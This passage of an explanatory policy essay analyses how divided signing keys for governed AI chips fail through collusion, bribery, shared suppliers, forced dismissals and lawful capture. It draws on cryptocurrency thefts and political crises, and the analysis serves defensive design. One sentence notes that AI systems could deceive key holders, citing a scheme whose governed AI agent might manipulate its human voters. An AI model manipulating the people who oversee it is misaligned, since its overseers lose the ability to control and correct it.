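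Deputies can help when a key holder is ill or can't travel. Suppose each of the five institutions has a deputy who can sign in place of the main key holder, and every person has the same 5 percent risks as before. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of deadlock falls to less than one in six million, but the chance of capture rises from 0.12 to 0.8 percent because a faction has twice as many people to choose from. Each deputy should have a separate key so that the public can see who signed. Borrowing the main holder's key would hide the delegation, as Eisenhower's secret instructions to nuclear commanders did. The chip should also count only one signature from each institution.

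A deputy also shouldn't be able to overrule a main key holder who has refused. The rule could let the deputy sign only after the main key holder has been silent for 14 days, so that a signed refusal would block the deputy. But whoever delivers the update to the chip can leave out the refusal, so the chip would need the log's witnesses to confirm that nobody had filed one.

### Emergency orders that lapse

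An earthquake or an attack might leave too few key holders able to sign. One response, inferred here from the other designs, is to let two of the five sign an order that lasts seven days. The chips would then return to the previous ruleset unless three holders had confirmed the order. This route needs fewer signatures because some holders are missing, whereas the emergency route in the section on chip checks needs extra signatures because it skips a waiting period.

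The chip can't verify that anyone is missing, so for those seven days the country in effect has a 2-of-5 rule, which carries a much higher chance of capture. The two signers could also issue a new order every week with one number changed. A chip could prevent this by limiting the total time under emergency orders to, say, 14 days in any 90, whatever the orders contain.

Some harm from a temporary order would last after it expired. If two captured key holders lifted the limits for a friendly company with 100,000 H100s, those chips could perform up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a week, and the company would keep the resulting model after the old limits returned. Temporary orders should therefore only be able to tighten the rules. The signers could still shut down a rival for two weeks, although a baseline ruleset would protect the rival's smaller uses.

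Key holders could instead approve emergency rulesets in advance, but whoever stores the files would then control their use, as with ICANN's early signing in 2020. If the chips accept only new temporary orders and too many key holders are still missing after 14 days, the old rules return even if the emergency continues.

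## How collusion, coercion and replacement of key holders defeat the split

Key holders who fall under one faction's control can still produce valid signatures, and the chips will act on those signatures. The likelihood of this depends more on what the key holders have in common than on how many there are.

Suppose any three of five key holders can approve a ruleset, and a faction has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each of them in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it corrupts exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent, and the chance that it corrupts at least three is 0.86 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that one actor controls three holders at once, perhaps because one minister can dismiss them or one contractor runs their equipment, the chance of capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8 percent.

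These figures are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which precautions matter most.

| Change | Chance of capture |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 percent |
| Halve each holder's own risk, to 5 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Halve the risk of shared control, to 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Use a 4-of-7 rule, with a 5 percent chance that one actor controls four | 5.3 percent |
| Use a 4-of-5 rule, still with a 5 percent chance that one actor controls three | 1.0 percent |

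Better safes and stricter vetting at all five institutions would help much less than removing some of what they share. Adding two holders hardly helps if one actor can still control enough holders to sign. A 4-of-5 rule protects the key much better because an actor who controls three holders must still corrupt one of the other two, which has a 19 percent chance of success. However, the rule also lets any two holders block a signature.

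### Party loyalty and bribes

If members of one party run the agencies and lead the legislature, they could approve an abusive rule without secretly colluding, and might sincerely think it was good policy. Aarne and Petrie expect something similar among states, because a state whose votes were divided among several representatives would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. They add that states could collude against any member too small to block a rule alone, for example to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Some might welcome that as a check on a state that had become too powerful. A domestic majority could make the same argument about a large AI company, and would sometimes be right.

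A briber can start with the cheapest holders. If the five holders' prices were $1 million, $2 million, $5 million, $20 million and $50 million, a 3-of-5 approval would cost $8 million, however honest the other two were. If the rule always required the court's approval, the briber would have to meet the court's price. Paying three holders to refuse would also cost $8 million and would be easier to hide, because a holder can always claim to have doubts about a ruleset.

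### Several keys under one roof

Most of the recent evidence on how divided keys fail comes from cryptocurrency companies, which often split keys and whose losses are hard to conceal. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*, the security firm Blockaid attributes about $790 million of the $1.1 billion stolen in that period to misuse of privileged keys. Flaws in code accounted for nearly four-fifths of the incidents but much less of the money. Blockaid sells protection against such thefts, so it has an interest in these figures. Thieves also differ from a political faction because they need control for only a few minutes.

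The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for an online game. In 2022, moving money out of Ronin required signatures from five of nine key holders. Sky Mavis ran four of them. In November 2021, the Axie DAO, the organization behind a fifth, had let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf because the network was overloaded. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the arrangement ended in December but nobody revoked the permission. An intruder who got into Sky Mavis's systems in March 2022 could therefore obtain all five signatures.

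The thief took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a digital dollar. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company noticed the theft six days later, after a user complained that a withdrawal had failed. The company had set the threshold at five because some validators' machines kept falling behind. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight.

Common control of the keys looks like a bigger problem in the Ronin theft than the small number of validators, which Ronin initially blamed. Once the thief had Sky Mavis's four keys, only one of the other five was needed. If each of those five had an independent 10 percent chance of being stolen, the thief had a 41 percent chance of getting at least one. Under the later 8-of-9 rule, the thief would have needed four of the five, and the chance would have been about 0.05 percent. However, that rule would also have let any two validators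 freeze withdrawals.

A court might create the same weakness by letting a ministry's server request the court's signature automatically during a busy month. The signing device should enforce a fixed expiry date for any such permission.

Multichain, which moved assets between blockchains, depended even more on one person. Its user agreement promised that no single person could control the system, according to the claimant in the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). Multichain did not defend the case, so the court never tested the claimant's account. But the company confirmed in July 2023 that all its joint-signing servers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Chinese police had detained him and taken his computers, phones and key-storage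 devices. His colleagues lost access to the servers.

On July 7 someone moved more than $127 million out of Multichain. Two days later, according to the company, Zhaojun's sister transferred another $220 million to wallets she controlled. Police detained her too, and Multichain closed. Sharing the computation did not prevent capture, because whoever controlled the one cloud account controlled everything. One arrest also caused deadlock by leaving the staff unable to operate the system.

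A shared supplier can expose several key holders to the same attack, even if they have never met. *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* (White) describes thefts from more than 300 owners of a popular device for storing keys. The manufacturer traced the affected devices to one reseller in Southeast Asia, and researchers who opened some of them found an added chip that sent out the owner's secrets. If five institutions bought their HSMs in one government order, someone who tampered with the delivery could get all five keys. The institutions should buy separately and use at least two makers, even though this costs more.

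### Signers who cannot see what they approve

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025, in a theft that the FBI attributes to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). A transfer from the affected wallet needed at least three signers, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The required signers used their own keys to approve the fraudulent transfer.

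Bybit's signers all relied on another company's wallet service, whose display the thieves had altered. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the signers saw what appeared to be a legitimate, routine transfer. The altered code affected only Bybit's wallets, so the service's other customers had no reason to raise an alarm. An investigator quoted by Communications of the ACM said the signers had not checked the full details on their separate signing devices.

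If three signers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a false transfer on their own equipment, the chance that all three miss it is one in eight. If they all look at the same false screen, they are no more likely to catch it than one signer. Holders of chip policy keys would face the same danger if they all used one contractor's program to read proposed rulesets. Reproducible builds protect against this only if each institution checks the file on equipment that the contractor does not supply.

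Drift, another exchange, had given its administrative powers to a five-member Security Council, any two of whom could act without a waiting period. On April 1, 2026, attackers took over those powers and drained about $285 million. The company found no flaw in its programs and no evidence of stolen keys, The Hacker News (2026) reported. According to Blockaid, the attackers had persuaded members to sign approvals that looked harmless, then used them later. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) calls the theft an exploitation of human trust and blames North Korean operatives.

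The council had changed its membership on March 27, and four of its five members were new. Wublock's *Drift Loses $285 Million*, citing the company's own timeline, reports that by March 30 the attackers seemed to have usable approvals from two of the five again. Replacing key holders is therefore a weak remedy if the attacker already understands how the group works and can approach its members. An expiry date on every approval and a public delay before it takes effect would have helped more.

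In the largest case so far, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on October 29, 2026. Binance first suspected that an intruder had used an engineer's laptop to submit false withdrawals, and found no sign of leaked keys, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). It then reported further points of entry. The analysis firm TRM Labs concluded that Binance's own signing system had signed the thieves' transactions, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. Two days after the theft, Binance had not established how the breach happened, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

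If TRM Labs is right, the thieves didn't need the keys because they controlled the requests. Nothing published so far shows whether several independent people had to approve those requests, so the case is poor evidence about divided keys. It more clearly illustrates the risk of an office signing chip licenses automatically. An intruder who could add requests to the office's queue would receive valid licenses without contacting a key holder.

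AI systems could also deceive the key holders. Chandra and colleagues propose a licensing scheme in which human voters govern an AI agent. They consider manipulation of the voters by that agent the scheme's main unsolved problem, and they leave protection against collusion to other systems.

### When a court orders a signature

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it would run only software that Apple had signed. The order required Apple to write and sign a version of its software that lacked the erase feature and would run only on that phone. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work.

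Apple fought the order. It estimated that complying would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that the government would soon ask for the same thing on other phones. The Justice Department suggested in a March filing that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred. A magistrate judge in New York had already refused a similar request in a drug case. The day before the California hearing, the government asked to postpone it because someone had offered another way into the phone. A week later the government dropped the case, and no appeals court decided whether a judge can compel a signature.

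Apple could have made the signature the FBI wanted on its own. If policy keys were divided among institutions, a government would need orders against several of them, and each could appeal. That would help if the institutions answered to different courts. ICANN's two sites lack this protection, because both are in the United States.

A statute could give key holders an explicit right to refuse. The Supreme Court has held that the All Writs Act only fills gaps, so a judge could not use it to override such a statute. But the legislature could repeal the protection. A secrecy order would work less well against governed chips than against a phone, because chips that accept only publicly logged rulesets would reject a secret one.

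### Dismissing the person who refuses

The US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes almost 90% of federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. Other agencies decide what the government owes and certify each payment, and the bureau then sends the money. This divides power between departments, but all of them answer to the president.

In January 2025, people connected to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, sought access to the Treasury's payment systems. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, resisted. According to press reports, officials wanted to use the systems to hold up foreign aid payments, and Lebryk doubted that the Treasury could lawfully stop payments that another agency had certified. The department put him on leave, and he announced his retirement on January 31. The new treasury secretary, Scott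 Bessent, approved access at about the same time.

The Treasury said that the access was read-only, but later told a court that it had mistakenly given one team member's account the ability to make changes for a brief period. Nineteen states sued on February 7, and a judge temporarily blocked the access early the next day. Lebryk's departure was thus a visible warning, and opponents acted on it within about a week, but the team already had access by then. The court later let trained and vetted team members back into the systems.

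Legal limits on dismissal may not help in time either. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies, in one evening. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In September a judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

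A chip could enforce such a notice period more reliably if each key holder had a personal key and the chip accepted a successor's key only after it had been in the public log for 30 days. A government that fired a key holder would then have to wait a month before the replacement could sign. If the key instead belonged to the office and was stored in an HSM at the ministry, the new official could get the PIN from the staff and sign on the first day.

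A dismissed official with a personal key might keep signing without legal authority, or sell the key. The chip could limit this danger by refusing any key after its holder's official term ends. Approving a successor, like any change to the key list, should take more signatures than approving an ordinary ruleset.

Long, staggered terms slow down a leader who relies on lawful appointments. If five holders serve ten-year terms and one term ends every two years, a leader gets two scheduled appointments in four years, one short of the three needed. But holders also resign or die. If each of the other three has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will leave during those four years. Most members of the Federal Reserve's board leave before their staggered 14-year terms end.

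### Making secret collusion riskier

Refreshing shares helps when a thief collects them slowly. In the earlier example, the secret was 7 and the three holders had the shares 12, 0 and 5, all modulo 17. To refresh them, the holders jointly create a random line that crosses the vertical axis at zero, such as 3x, and add its values to their shares. The new shares are 15, 6 and 14. Holders 1 and 3 still recover the secret, because 10 × 15 + 8 × 14 = 262, which is 7 modulo 17. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets 10 × 12 + 8 × 14 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17 instead of 7.

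If the holders refresh their shares every month and erase the old ones, a thief has to steal enough shares to sign within the same month. Refreshing does not stop a bribed official, who receives a new share each time. If each holder signs with a separate key, there are no shares to refresh, though a court that splits its own key among three judges could refresh those shares.

Even replacing keys very often may not prevent theft. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, replaced its signing key every three days and needed 100 of 150 holders to sign. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that someone stole about that amount in 2026 with a transaction signed by the key. Chainflip said it had found and fixed the cause of the exposure, but it had not published the details. A flaw in software that all the holders used seems more likely than a hundred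 separate betrayals, given the number of holders and how briefly each key lasted, but this is a guess.

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021 to identify holders who betray the group. A corrupt holder could hide their share in a computer program and sell it to a buyer, who would recover the secret by entering enough other shares. Under Shamir's method, an investigator who seized the program might be unable to prove whose share was inside. A traceable scheme lets the investigator run the program on specially chosen inputs, work out who sold the share, and produce evidence that can convince a court. It also prevents investigators from framing an honest holder.

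But tracing works only if someone first finds the program. It also helps little if the corrupt holders never sell their shares and instead sign an abusive ruleset through the normal procedure.

Secret sharing with snitching, a scheme published in 2024 by Dziembowski, Faust, Lizurej and Mielniczuk, is meant to make conspirators afraid of each other. If a group covertly reconstructs the secret, at least one member gets a proof that the others cheated, which that member could exchange for a reward or immunity. The scheme assumes that one machine can do a certain calculation quickly, but that several machines whose owners distrust each other can't practically share it. It therefore protects less well against conspirators who trust one another enough to use a single machine, as members of a disciplined faction might.

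Both techniques protect a secret against unauthorized reconstruction, so they suit backups and threshold keys better than separate signatures. Separate signatures expose officials more simply, because everyone can see who signed. That deters an official who fears prosecution or the next election. It also helps anyone paying or threatening the official, because the signature proves that the official obeyed. Many countries adopted the secret ballot partly to deny this proof to people who bought votes or bullied voters.

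In 2022, Boneh and Komlo proposed a threshold signature that hides the signers from the public but lets anyone with a tracing key identify them. The country would have to decide who should hold the tracing key, and a faction that got it could find out who had cooperated. Identifying signers publicly seems better when key holders exercise public power. Legislators mostly vote on the record because they too exercise public power, even though this lets party leaders punish them.

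### Resisting an open order

None of these techniques would stop a government that openly orders officials to sign and arrests those who refuse. It need not worry about leaving evidence if it controls the prosecutors, and it can promise pardons in advance.

Placing some key holders abroad makes them harder to arrest. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government data in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protection similar to an embassy's. A country could keep a policy key in such a place. But staff who still take orders from home would probably sign when told to, and the government could threaten their relatives. An independent foreign institution would be harder to coerce, but it would have a say in domestic law, which few legislatures would accept. Foreign organizations are better suited to witnessing the public log, which gives them no power to write rules.

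A duress signal lets a threatened person seem to comply while raising an alarm. A key holder might have two PINs, one for normal use and one that secretly marks the signature as forced. If chips rejected marked signatures, the person making the threat could test the signed ruleset on any chip, see it fail, and come back angrier. The signature must therefore work normally while the alarm goes somewhere else. The alarm is useful only if a delay gives someone time to cancel the ruleset.

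Banks have considered a similar idea for customers whom robbers force to withdraw cash. The US Federal Trade Commission studied these emergency PINs in 2010 and found no cash machine that had ever used them, so it had no evidence of how well they worked in practice. A political case would be harder, because the alarm can't go to the police if the police are making the threat. The log's witnesses, the courts and several newspapers would be better recipients.

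The public delay described earlier would also help against an open order if someone the faction doesn't control can cancel the rule in time. The faction would have to keep control of the government and keep its signers obedient until the waiting period ended.

### Lawful control and physical seizure

The hardest case is a faction that lawfully controls every institution whose signature the chips require. Hungary shows how this can happen. The Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution without any other party's votes. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and changed the nomination procedure so that it could choose judges alone. It also lowered the general retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which quickly forced out more than 200. The European Union's highest court ruled against the retirement law in 2012, but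 new judges already held many of the vacated posts.

By 2013 the party's nominees held a majority on the Constitutional Court. If Hungary had divided policy keys among the ministries, parliament and that court, one party would have controlled all of them within about three years. Each signature would have come from the lawful holder of the office. Larger thresholds and better cryptography would not have prevented this, and a constitutional amendment might have removed a rule requiring the opposition's consent. Existing chips could have kept enforcing that rule, but the government could have ordered new ones without it.

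A faction could also send soldiers to the data centers. It could deny computing to everyone else without a policy key by cutting the power. It could probably also use the captured chips, within their current rules, until their licenses ran out. With 90-day licenses and evenly spread renewal dates, the average chip would have 45 days left. During that time, the faction could run existing models, perhaps for surveillance or propaganda.

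Divided keys still give some protection here that an ordinary data center lacks. The soldiers could not raise a training limit or renew the chips' licenses without enough key holders, and opening the enclosures should destroy the chips' secrets. Key holders who stayed free could let the captured chips stop by not renewing their licenses. But the faction would know this and would probably go after those key holders when it seized the chips. It could also threaten to let hospitals lose their computing unless the remaining key holders signed.

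### How much time refusals can buy

Supporters of divided keys can reply that a faction would have to coerce, dismiss or replace several people in public, which would give everyone else time to react. Some historical evidence supports this.

On October 20, 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order the same evening. The two refusals delayed the firing by only hours, but they turned it into a national crisis. Within days, Nixon agreed to surrender White House tapes he had been withholding. A new prosecutor took over in November, and Nixon resigned the following August.

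In that chain of command, Nixon needed only one willing official after two had refused. If approval had required all three officials' signatures, Bork's alone would not have been enough, and Nixon would have had to replace the other two and wait for the chips to accept their successors' keys.

A dispute in March 2004 was closer to a license renewal. President George W. Bush had to reauthorize a secret surveillance program about every 45 days, and the attorney general normally certified that it was legal. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused. The White House renewed the program anyway with a signature from the president's own lawyer, which it could do because no machine checked for Comey's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials then prepared to resign. The prospect of losing them all at once led Bush to agree within days to change the program, even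 though the public knew nothing of the dispute at the time.

Some attempts to seize power also collapse quickly when enough people refuse to cooperate. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against martial law, and he lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Soviet coup of August 1991 lasted three days. If either attempt had depended on a new chip ruleset with a 14-day delay, it would have failed before the ruleset took effect.

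These are a few famous cases, and none involved policy keys. Most occurred in countries where courts, legislators or the press could still act on a warning. Hungary's opposition had about three years of public warnings and a favorable ruling from a European court, but Fidesz still gained control of the Constitutional Court.
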